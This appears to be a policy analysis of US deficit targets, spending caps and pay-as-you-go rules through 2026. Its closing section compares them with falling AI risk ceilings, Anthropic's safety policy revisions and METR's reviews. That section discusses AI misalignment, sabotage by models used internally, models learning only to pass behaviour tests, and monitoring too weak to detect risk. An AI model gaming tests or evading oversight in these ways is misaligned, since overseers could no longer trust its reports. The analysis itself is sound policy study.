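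They report that Gramlich (1990), in *U.S. Federal Budget Deficits and Gramm-Rudman-Hollings*, also found little support for the law's effectiveness. They place Reischauer in the same group, although his testimony was somewhat more favorable. He believed the Act's main effect had been "to restrain new spending initiatives". Nondefense discretionary programs had grown no faster than GNP, even though many in Congress wanted to expand them.

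*Federal Budget Rules* (Auerbach 2008) explains how a rule could have this effect even though a majority could repeal it. Suppose every member of Congress would give up a favorite program to lower the deficit, but only if the others did the same. A member who gives one up alone loses the program, and the deficit stays high. Under a limit, more money for one program means less for another, so members have a reason to block each other's requests. The majority may keep the limit because it prefers this result.

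Some evidence fits this account. Under the Act, senators needed 60 votes to waive an objection to legislation that broke the budget limits. The Heritage Foundation credited this requirement with stopping dozens of expensive proposals, though it did not list them. Mitchell described a bitter Senate dispute in 1989 over how to pay for new anti-drug programs. These examples concern rules for passing new legislation, which Congress could have adopted without a schedule of falling deficit targets. The examples are therefore better evidence for making Congress pay for new programs than for the targets themselves.

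Auerbach also tested whether Congress behaved differently under the Act by estimating how nondefense discretionary spending responded to the previous year's budget balance and to the strength of the economy. He found no clear response from 1975 to 1985. From 1987 to 1990, each dollar of improvement in the budget balance was followed by about 16 cents of additional spending the next year. A deficit target should produce this pattern, because a smaller deficit leaves more room to spend before reaching the limit. But he estimated three numbers from only four annual observations, and an equation like that would closely fit almost any four years.

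For a second test, Auerbach used CBO's estimates of new tax and spending laws in nine half-year periods. On average, the laws of each period raised revenue by 0.06 percent of potential GDP, the output of an economy working at normal capacity, and cut spending by 0.08 percent. After he adjusted for the state of the budget and the economy, the revenue increase remained but the spending cut disappeared. This pattern is hard to attribute to a law that threatened only spending cuts, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. He calls any conclusion that the rules controlled deficits "highly tentative".

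### One government and five years

Congress passed the Act because it was worried about deficits, and the same worry could have led it to cut them without the Act. This is the main problem in judging the targets' effect, and more sophisticated statistics would not solve it, because economists have no similar government without targets to use as a comparison. The few available years also included a major tax reform, a stock market crash and the end of the defense buildup.

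State governments allow a better test because their rules differ. Lutz and Follette found that states with strict balanced-budget rules kept larger reserves than states with weak ones. States with strict rules also tended to have less debt, with a correlation of −0.36 for general obligation debt. The rules themselves probably made some difference, because the correlation with city and county debt, which the state rules do not cover, was almost exactly zero. If voters' dislike of debt explained both the strict rules and the low state debt, local governments in those states should have borrowed less too.

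This evidence supports budget rules in general more than it supports the Act. Most state rules are in constitutions, which legislatures cannot easily change. Congress could rewrite the Act by an ordinary vote, and did so in 1987 and 1990, when the targets would have required large cuts. Even the Heritage Foundation, which wanted to keep the Act, acknowledged that states whose rules were only ordinary laws had been less successful at preventing deficits.

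The Act probably restrained some new spending, as both Reischauer's observations and the comparison between exempt and nonexempt programs suggest. The $59 billion estimate is likely too high because it includes the effect of a change in attitude that began before the Act. None of the studies can rule out an effect close to zero.

### The deficits after 1989

By 1990 the deficit had returned to its 1986 level in dollars, though it was lower relative to GNP, at 4.1 percent instead of 5.3. It then rose to $269 billion in 1991 and $290 billion in 1992. In 1993, the 1987 Act's target year for a balanced budget, the deficit was $255 billion.

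From 1986 to 1990 the government borrowed $335 billion less than CBO's August 1985 baseline had implied, and it avoided paying interest on that amount. Federal debt held by private investors rose from 21.6 percent of GNP in 1980 to 37.2 percent in 1986, and was 37.3 percent at the end of 1989. Whatever part of the reduction in borrowing the Act caused was a real saving, even though the deficit had grown large by 1990.

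However, some of the earlier improvement came from delaying costs. One-time savings moved costs into later years, and the budget mostly recorded the savings and loan losses when the government paid depositors, rather than as they built up during the 1980s. Poterba and colleagues argue that the budget should count the cost of a government guarantee when the government takes on the risk. That would have made the deficits before 1990 larger and the jump in 1990 smaller.

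In a 1994 study, Auerbach compared each year's deficit with CBO's first forecast for that year. New laws had reduced the deficits of 1988 to 1993 by an average of $154 billion a year. Congress left most of its deficit-reduction laws in place, but forecast errors offset the savings. The laws include the large 1990 agreement and some passed before the 1985 Act, so the figure does not measure the effect of the targets.

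The 1990 agreement could change how we judge the Act, because CBO expected the agreement to save far more than anyone has credited to the targets directly. Lutz and Follette accept that the failure to meet the 1990 target may have led to the budget summit, in which case the Act deserves some credit for the agreement. But they also suggest that growing concern about deficits may have produced both the Act and the summit.

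## Spending caps and pay-as-you-go from 1991 to 2026

The 1990 Act's limits on new laws lasted longer than the deficit targets. Congress kept to them for most of the 1990s and extended them twice. It began to waive them once the budget was in surplus and let them lapse in 2002. Another pay-as-you-go law, in force since 2010, has never led to a sequester.

### The caps and PAYGO in the 1990s

The 1990 Act produced only two sequesters, both for fiscal 1991 and both by accident. In April 1991 Congress corrected the drafting error that caused the first and restored the money it had taken from international programs. But extra spending in the same law put domestic programs about $2 million over their cap. Two weeks later President Bush had to cut them by 0.0013 percent, or $13 per million dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Comptroller General later concluded that OMB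 could have avoided this cut by leaving out $26 million that the law had exempted. Congress approved $45.3 billion in extra spending that April, mostly for the Gulf War, and designated $44.0 billion of it as emergency spending, which did not count against the caps.

The caps were set to become much tighter in 1994. Reischauer (1991), in *Statement of Robert D. Reischauer*, told a House task force that appropriations would have to be $24.9 billion below their inflation-adjusted level in 1994 and $42.8 billion below it in 1995. If Congress funded defense at the President's request, domestic programs would end up almost 10 percent below their inflation-adjusted level. Congress was already meeting the 1992 limit on outlays partly by delaying when agencies could commit their money, which would make the 1993 limit harder to meet. Reischauer warned that under the earlier deficit laws, "when targets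 become too tough to meet, the targets get raised."

This time Congress did not raise the caps. In 1993 it left those for 1994 and 1995 unchanged and added new ones through 1998, and in 1997 it extended the caps and PAYGO through 2002. The Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, so Congress could meet the caps largely by shrinking the armed forces, which was easier than cutting domestic programs by a tenth.

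No PAYGO sequester took place either. Congress reset the scorecard several times, and some of these resets made the rule stricter. For example, after passing a large deficit-reduction law, Congress could remove the savings from the scorecard so that later Congresses could not use them to pay for tax cuts or new benefits.

### How much the rules contributed to the surpluses

The deficit peaked at $290 billion in 1992 and then fell every year until 1998, when the government ran a surplus of $69 billion, its first since 1969.

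In 1991 Reischauer said the deficit would be "even worse" without the 1990 Act and its predecessors, and that the caps and PAYGO were stopping new laws from using up the savings agreed in 1990. He did not estimate the size of the effect, and he acknowledged that projected deficits were higher than they had been after the 1985 Act passed.

For the projections in his testimony, CBO assumed that Congress would obey the caps, that similar caps would continue after 1995, and that tax and benefit laws would stay the same. The projections therefore show roughly what the 1990 agreement and its rules would have produced without further laws or economic surprises. The table compares the projection for fiscal 2000 with the actual results in CBO's historical data, in billions of dollars.

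| Fiscal 2000 | Projected in 1991 | Actual | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,802 | 2,025 | 223 |
| Discretionary spending | 658 | 615 | 43 |
| Direct spending, minus fees and similar receipts | 1,090 | 951 | 139 |
| Net interest | 323 | 223 | 100 |
| Deficit (−) or surplus | −269 | 236 | 505 |

Obeying the rules would have left a large deficit. Most of the $505 billion improvement came from revenue, direct spending and interest. Congress raised income taxes on high earners in 1993 and cut Medicare payments in 1997, but the long economic expansion and the stock market boom probably mattered more for revenue. Interest costs were lower because the government borrowed less than CBO had expected and paid lower rates.

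The comparison does not measure the full effect of the rules, because the projection already included the savings from the caps. It also cannot show what Congress would have done with the extra revenue without PAYGO. A fixed deficit target would have let Congress use the revenue for tax cuts or new spending, but PAYGO still required Congress to offset the cost of new laws, so the revenue reduced the deficit. Auerbach had criticized the 1990 Act because it did not require anyone to correct forecast errors. In the late 1990s the errors were favorable, and the same feature helped turn the deficit into a surplus.

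### Waivers during the surpluses, 1998–2002

Once the deficit was gone, members of Congress disagreed about whether PAYGO still applied. The stated purpose of the 1990 Act was to prevent laws that increased the deficit. In 1999 the House Budget Committee called the law "somewhat unclear" about what happened in a surplus. OMB's director, Jacob Lew, replied that the rule remained in force. Lew was right about the text, since OMB tested the balance on the scorecard rather than that of the whole budget.

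Congress instead found ways around the limits. It designated $4.5 billion for the 2000 census as emergency spending, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years. In mid-2000 a supplemental spending law put fiscal 2000 outlays $6.8 billion over the cap. It also barred the sequester this would have triggered and the alternative penalty, a lower cap for the next year. Congress then raised the fiscal 2001 cap to fit the appropriations it was about to pass. In December 2000 its final budget law of the year required OMB to reset a PAYGO balance of $10.5 billion to zero.

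Rewriting the deficit targets in 1987 and 1990 had taken months of negotiation, but these waivers needed only a short provision in a spending bill that most members already wanted to pass. The amounts were also small next to the fiscal 2000 surplus of $236 billion, so few people had reason to object.

In April 2001 President George W. Bush recommended renewing the caps and PAYGO, but in June he signed a tax cut expected to cost about $1.35 trillion through 2011, without offsetting savings. A law signed in January 2002 cleared the PAYGO balance for that fiscal year. The caps expired on September 30, 2002, as did PAYGO for new laws. The President would still have had to order sequesters through 2006 to offset earlier laws, but in December 2002 Congress set all the remaining balances to zero. The budget had already returned to deficit, with a shortfall of $158 billion in fiscal 2002.

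### The pay-as-you-go law of 2010

Congress restored PAYGO in February 2010 in a law that also raised the debt limit. The new version has no expiration date and is designed to prevent the timing tricks of the 1980s. OMB keeps two scorecards, one that spreads the cost of each law evenly over five years and another that spreads it over ten. A law that costs $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten adds $2 billion a year to the first scorecard and $4 billion a year to the second. Moving a payment from one year to the next usually changes neither figure.

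If either scorecard shows a net cost for the current budget year when a session of Congress ends, the President must cut nonexempt direct spending by the larger of the two amounts. No President has ever had to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) explains that Congress has repeatedly kept costs off the scorecards or erased them afterward. The table gives the totals for 2010 to 2025, which are not adjusted for inflation and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

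| Method | Removed from the ten-year scorecard ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Exceptions for existing policies in the 2010 law | 355 |
| Emergency designations | 2,042 |
| Exclusions written into later laws | 7,826 |
| Balances set to zero | 6,848 |
| Total | 17,072 |

The largest exclusion, $3.9 trillion, was for a law at the end of 2012 that made most of the 2001 tax cuts permanent. Congress also excluded $1.5 trillion for the 2017 tax cuts and more than $1 trillion for the first large pandemic relief law. Both parties used these methods for tax cuts and spending.

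Congress sometimes made the scorecard look better than the budget by excluding expensive laws while counting ones that saved money. In 2018 it set the balances to zero for the first time. The ten-year scorecard showed $55 billion in savings at the time, but it excluded the 2017 tax law, signed less than two months earlier.

An exclusion is harder to include in a reconciliation bill, the kind that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* notes that senators could object to the exclusion as unrelated to the bill's purpose. Congress therefore has to pass it in a separate bill, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. For the 2017 tax cuts, Congress passed the exclusion in a spending bill just before the tax law.

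In principle this gives the minority party a veto over large tax cuts or benefit increases that the majority passes alone, but to use it the minority would have to accept cuts to Medicare and other programs. After Democrats passed a $1.9 trillion pandemic relief law by reconciliation in March 2021, the two parties agreed to postpone the resulting cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), in December 2021 Congress moved the 2022 balance to 2023. A year later it moved the 2023 and 2024 balances to 2025. In December 2024 it set all the balances to zero, which removed $2.4 trillion from the ten-year scorecard.

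Each postponement made the eventual cut larger, as missed deficit targets had in the 1980s. PAYGO avoids the part of that problem caused by recessions and bad forecasts, but it cannot stop Congress from creating a gap through its own laws and carrying it forward.

It is harder to know what PAYGO prevented. Some members may have dropped smaller proposals because they could not find an offset, and those proposals do not appear in the totals. But the law has not stopped the most expensive bills. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to revise, replace or repeal it.

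### The spending caps of 2011 and 2023

Caps on appropriations had more effect. In 2011 House Republicans refused to raise the debt limit without spending cuts, and the resulting Budget Control Act capped discretionary spending from 2012 to 2021. A joint committee of Congress also had to find at least $1.2 trillion in further savings. If it failed, automatic cuts would produce those savings, with half coming from defense, as under the 1985 Act.

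The committee failed in November 2011, even though both parties disliked the automatic cuts that failure would trigger. The cuts began on March 1, 2013, after a two-month delay, and took 7.8 percent from most defense appropriations and 5.0 percent from most others. Congress let most of them stand for the rest of the fiscal year. This sequester was much larger than any that had lasted under the 1985 Act, and it weakens the view that Congress will always cancel painful automatic cuts.

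For later years, the law lowered the caps instead of cutting each program by the same percentage. Congress then raised the lowered caps every two years.

| Law | Years covered | Increase in the caps ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | 2014–2015 | about 63 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | 2016–2017 | about 80 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | 2018–2019 | about 296 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | 2020–2021 | about 320 |

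The first two increases were modest, and discretionary outlays still fell from $1,347 billion in 2011 to $1,169 billion in 2015. The withdrawal of troops from Iraq and Afghanistan and the end of the 2009 economic stimulus also contributed to the decline. The last two increases removed most of the restraint. Congress also labeled some ordinary military spending as war costs, which the caps did not cover.

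The 2011 law's sequester of nonexempt direct spending is still in effect. The law originally required these cuts each year through 2021, including a 2 percent cut in Medicare payments, but Congress has repeatedly extended them, most recently through fiscal 2032 (OMB 2025). Congress suspended the Medicare cut for almost two years during the pandemic, then let it resume. The cuts have probably lasted because they are small and familiar, and because each extension produces savings on paper that Congress can use to pay for something else.

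The next caps came from another debt-limit agreement, in 2023. They allowed $1,590 billion in base appropriations for fiscal 2024 and $1,606 billion for 2025. Congressional leaders and the White House also agreed on adjustments, outside the text of the law, that let domestic agencies spend tens of billions more. The caps expired after two years, and Congress had set none for 2026 when CBO estimated that year's appropriations in January 2026. CBO's *H.R. 7148, Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) describes base spending as the kind that caps limit "in years when those limits are in place."

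### The 2025 tax and spending law

In July 2025 President Trump signed a reconciliation law, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that extended the 2017 tax cuts and changed other taxes and spending. OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) recorded that the year's laws added $4.4 trillion to deficits through 2035, mostly because of this one. That put $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard and $444 billion a year on the ten-year scorecard. Under the 2010 law, Trump would have had to order $529 billion in cuts for fiscal 2026.

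The exemptions and the 4 percent limit on Medicare cuts would have kept direct spending cuts from reaching that amount. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimated that up to $200 billion could be cut, less than two-fifths of what the law required. Even that would probably have eliminated most of the funding for many nonexempt programs other than Medicare. Reischauer had made the same point about the 1990 sequester, which he thought had become too large to be credible.

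Congress prevented the sequester through the law that ended a 42-day government shutdown. Trump signed it on November 12, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). One sentence in the law set every balance on both pay-as-you-go scorecards to zero when the session ended. The bill needed some Democratic votes in the Senate. Democrats had opposed the tax law, but keeping the balances would have triggered cuts to Medicare and other programs without undoing the tax cuts.

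OMB also disputed how the 2010 law measures costs. Under the law's baseline, the 2017 tax cuts would expire on schedule, so extending them counted as a cost. The administration thought the baseline should have had them continue, and by that measure it credited the 2025 law with saving $1.4 trillion. OMB used the legal baseline for the official balances, so the dispute did not affect the result. But if Congress adopted the administration's baseline, it could extend a temporary tax cut forever without any PAYGO cost.

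OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026), published in June, carried forward balances of zero. On June 10, 2026, Trump signed a second reconciliation law that provides about $70 billion for immigration enforcement, according to NSDA's *June 10, 2026 President signs $70B reconciliation 2.0 packages* (2026). The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Scores FY 2026 Reconciliation at $72 Billion* reported that CBO had estimated a draft would add $72 billion to deficits over a decade. If OMB counts the whole amount over the next five years, the five-year scorecard will show a cost of about $14 billion a year.

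After the session of Congress ends in early January 2027, OMB will decide whether the law requires a sequester. Congress can still clear the scorecard before then. Republicans, who lost both chambers in the November elections, had hoped to pass a third reconciliation bill with $350 billion for defense. By November 19 they had no clear plan for it, according to *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg 2026).

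### Proposals for a deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP

Some members of Congress now want to return to a deficit target. In January 2026, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a House resolution calling for a deficit of no more than 3 percent of GDP by the end of fiscal 2030. Four senators introduced a similar resolution in March. CBO had projected a fiscal 2026 deficit of $1.9 trillion, or 5.8 percent of GDP. The actual deficit reached $2 trillion in the first 11 months of the fiscal year, according to *Federal budget deficit hits $2T in first 11 months of fiscal year* (Revell, 2026).

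The House resolution would express an opinion without binding anyone. Its text, published by the legislative tracking site Bill Sponsor, asks the House Budget Committee to recommend within 180 days ways to enforce the target, possibly including points of order and a "backstop mechanism". *ICYMI* (2026), a March statement from the Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker, describes the goal as 3 percent by 2036, although the resolution that Smucker cosponsored says 2030.

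To reach 3 percent of GDP by 2030, the deficit would have to fall by about 0.7 percent of GDP a year from its projected 2026 level. The 1985 Act required a slightly faster decline, about 0.85 percent of GDP a year from 1985 to 1991. With a 2036 deadline, the deficit would have to fall by less than 0.3 percent of GDP a year, although Congress would also have to offset the growth in deficits that CBO expects under current law.

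The House Budget Committee held a hearing on the idea on March 26, 2026. Maya MacGuineas, president of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits, made the main case for it. MacGuineas (2026), in *Testimony of Maya MacGuineas*, argued that a 3 percent target was low enough to slowly reduce the debt relative to the economy. Meeting the target by 2036 would take about $10 trillion in savings over ten years, compared with $18.5 trillion for a balanced budget. She wanted budgets to meet the target "without gimmicks" and said that missing it should trigger automatic measures, but did not specify them.

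She does not mention the 1985 Act in her written testimony, although several people who dealt with it help run her organization. Panetta is one of its chairmen, and Penner, Reischauer and Stockman are directors.

House Budget Committee Chairman Jodey Arrington, a Texas Republican, did not mention Gramm-Rudman-Hollings in his opening remarks, but he made an argument that fits its history. He said that unachievable goals "give people an excuse to do nothing" (*Chairman Arrington Delivers Opening Remarks at 3% Deficit-to-GDP Framework Hearing*, 2026). He wanted to replace his party's usual goal of balancing the budget in ten years with a goal of reducing the deficit to 3 percent of GDP over the same period.

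One witness, Jonathan Burks of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group, did discuss the earlier law. He said that meeting its targets would have required more austerity than was "politically bearable". Burks (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jonathan W. Burks*, also pointed to the European Union, which has its own 3 percent deficit limit. He thought the limit had restrained governments at first but had proved politically impossible to enforce. In June 2025 the EU reprimanded a third of its members for exceeding it. Burks concluded that a target works only if politicians really agree on the need for smaller deficits. He still supported the proposal, partly because he thought the effort could help build that agreement.

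This explains why Congress abandoned the old targets, but it leaves out the forecast errors, one-time savings and single yearly estimate that weakened them. Kurt Couchman of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, came closer to addressing those problems when he wrote after the hearing that the deficit-to-GDP ratio varies too much for Congress to target directly (Couchman 2026). He favored more stable budget targets that would follow the 3 percent goal, along with automatic enforcement.

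Setting the target as a share of GDP solves part of the problem, because the permitted deficit grows with the economy and inflation. But a strict 3 percent limit would still require the largest savings in a recession, as the 1985 targets did. MacGuineas argued that 3 percent leaves some room for slower growth or occasional costs such as wars. That room would help only if the deficit were already close to the target when a recession began.

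Jared Bernstein, an economist who had advised President Biden, said deficit reduction should not hurt vulnerable people, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *House Budget Committee Examines 3% Deficit-to-GDP Target* (2026). Tom McClintock, a California Republican, doubted the value of long-term targets and urged the House Budget Committee to control spending now and produce a budget resolution.

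The administration's plans do not meet the goal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in June that the deficit could have "a three in front of it" by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. But The Center Square's *Bessent backs 3% deficit goal despite 5% budget forecasts* reported that Trump's latest budget projects deficits above 5 percent of GDP through 2029. Unless the House adopts its resolution before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

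## What the record suggests about falling AI risk ceilings

An AI risk ceiling is a stated limit on the estimated probability, or the expected harm, of an AI-caused catastrophe over a given period. For example, a government might forbid developers to train or release a system if doing so would raise the estimated chance of a catastrophe that year above 1 percent. A falling ceiling would drop each year on a schedule set in advance, as the permitted deficit did under the 1985 Act.

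A limit on probability applies equally to all catastrophes, whatever their size. Expected harm is the probability of each catastrophe multiplied by its size, so a 0.1 percent chance of an accident that kills 10 million people and a 1 percent chance of one that kills 1 million both come to 10,000 expected deaths.

The main reason to lower a ceiling over time is that small yearly risks add up. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is about 40 percent if the yearly risk is 1 percent, and about 10 percent if it is 0.2 percent. A government that wanted a ceiling of 0.2 percent might doubt that developers could meet it at once, so it might start at 1 percent and give them several years to improve their safeguards. Officials would also find a schedule easier to adopt than an immediate limit, because their successors would have to enforce the hardest part. Congress had the same reason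 to favor falling deficit targets in 1985.

Unlike the deficit targets, the ceiling could not fall to zero unless the government banned the technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can never reduce the risks of AI to precisely zero but can make them very small.

A separate ceiling for each company would also leave the total too high. If five companies each kept their risk to 0.2 percent and the risks were independent, the combined risk would be almost 1 percent.

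### Limits that developers have published

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, Anthropic was the first AI company to publish such a policy, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

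Anthropic's original policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards or pause. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which it first applied in May 2025, included classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, and protection against theft of the model.

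Limits like these tighten when models become more capable. This is an advantage if progress is faster than expected, because a ceiling that falls on a fixed schedule would not fall any sooner. But that ceiling would require developers to reduce risk even in a year when no model crossed a new threshold.

The policy also uses words where a risk ceiling would use a number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has a table of four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. For each, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe. For the first, they should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The table does not define "significantly" as a probability, and Anthropic acknowledged that one developer's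 view of a good risk assessment could differ greatly from another's. Developers could therefore still disagree about how much risk there was even if a numerical ceiling settled how much was allowed.

### Changes to the limits in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic issued six new versions of its policy between March 2025 and May 2026, and in November 2026 it announced further limits on its own work. The table lists the main changes, based on the company's revision log and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

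| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs; research automation threshold split in two | More detailed |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; regular public risk reports added | Looser on development, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, may request outside reviews | Stricter |
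| May 2026 | Threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons redefined | Depends on the case |
| November 2026 | 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successors; training of the next model delayed | Stricter |

In May 2025, Anthropic made a small but convenient change to its security standard, in the same month that it first had to meet it. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and Anthropic extended the exclusion to other sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor revision.

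The rewrite of February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic gave three reasons for it: the capability thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement alone. As an example of such a safeguard, it cited security against the most capable governments, which a report by the research organization RAND described as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

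Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in detail that it had addressed the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. The company admitted that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The February rewrite then removed the threshold and the requirement.

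Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite but came to view it more favorably, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish more about its risks. They also thought honesty about constraints was better than promises the company would not keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had changed some requirements "when inconvenient" and was basically giving up on hard commitments.

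Developers do not always loosen their limits, although the promise Anthropic withdrew was the strictest in its original policy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reported that later in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which AI models misbehaved. In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

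### A forecast as the test

A risk ceiling, like a deficit target, would apply to an estimate, and the methods for estimating AI risk are much less developed than those for forecasting deficits. According to Cotra, researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of good behavior, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. She thinks it is hard to confidently limit the risk even for a period of months.

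The risk of biological weapons shows how this could affect a ceiling. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, developers have more powerful models. If one expert put the risk at 0.1 percent and another at 1 percent, this evidence might not settle which was right, and a ceiling of 0.4 percent would allow the model under the first estimate and forbid it under the second.

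Some measures also depend on a baseline, as budget savings do. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the research automation threshold if AI capabilities advance at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. No one can observe how fast the company would have advanced without that help. The Straits Times reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. With a result that close to the threshold, a small change in the assumed baseline could determine whether the company has crossed it. OMB's estimate for fiscal 1989 was similarly close to the trigger.

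A yearly estimate would also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's second risk report covered February to July 2026 and appeared in mid-August. METR published its reviews of two sections in October and November, by which time the company had moved on to newer models. A law could avoid most of this problem by requiring a new estimate before each major training run or release, instead of relying on a single snapshot, as the 1985 Act did.

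### An estimator with a stake in the result

An AI developer that estimates its own risk has an even more direct interest in the result than OMB had in its deficit estimates. If the estimate is too high, the developer may have to delay a product. Since November 2026, Anthropic has also had public shareholders who could lose money from such a delay. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic itself argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a costly threshold.

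Outside review can expose weak arguments. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as very low.

METR's next review concerned misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that this was correct. They based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect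 a higher risk. Some examples withheld from the public version also made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A low risk estimate that depends on models' limited capabilities is a poor basis for a falling ceiling, because the estimate will rise as the models improve, while the ceiling requires it to fall. If the company's methods would not detect a higher risk, the company could also keep reporting compliance after the real risk had passed the limit.

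The review had other limitations. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its November work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public could check less of the reasoning, however. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the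 information could have helped other developers advance faster.

METR's position resembles CBO's after 1987. METR can publish a second opinion, but the company does not have to accept it. CBO had one advantage, because the President could not remove passages from its reports.

Giving the decision to an independent evaluator would help, but it would not make the estimates accurate. CBO's deficit forecast for fiscal 1990 was far too low, even though the agency had decades of data on taxes and spending. An evaluator of catastrophic AI risk has never observed the event it is trying to predict, so its honest errors could be larger than any bias it removed.

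### Reductions that last one year

Developers could meet a yearly risk ceiling with the equivalent of one-time savings. If a company expected a new model to put it over the limit in December, it could delay the release until January. Its estimated risk for the first year would fall, but it would then be releasing the same model under a lower ceiling.

Anthropic's recent delay moved the start of training from November to January, which shifts any risk from that work into 2027, although the company had no yearly ceiling to meet. Unlike the Defense Department's early payday, which only moved spending between years, a delay in training can also reduce risk permanently if the company uses the time well. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*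 (Amodei, 2026) had argued for slowing progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

An estimator would have to separate improvements from postponements, and the company would have an incentive to describe every postponement as an improvement. Congress did much the same to get around the 1987 Act's rule against shifted payments.

Which models count toward a ceiling could matter even more. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's risk reports cover all of its public models, but internal ones only when the company decides that they could pose significant additional risks. If a ceiling applied only to public models, a developer could comply by keeping its strongest system for its own staff. This might reduce misuse by criminals but would do little about sabotage. Anthropic's policy says that in the near term, sabotage risk will probably come mostly from systems that AI companies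 use heavily themselves, because those systems could interfere with how the company trains and tests their successors.

### A penalty that grows

The rest of this section uses an invented schedule with yearly ceilings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 percent. Suppose the estimated risk would stay at 0.8 percent without new safeguards. Developers would comply in the first two years, but they would have to remove a quarter of the risk by the third year, half by the fourth and three-quarters by the fifth. If more capable models had meanwhile doubled the underlying risk to 1.6 percent, developers would have to remove seven-eighths of it to meet the fifth-year ceiling.

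The gap could grow faster than it did under the deficit law, because AI capabilities have been advancing very quickly. Projected deficits in the late 1980s often failed to fall, but they did not usually double within a few years.

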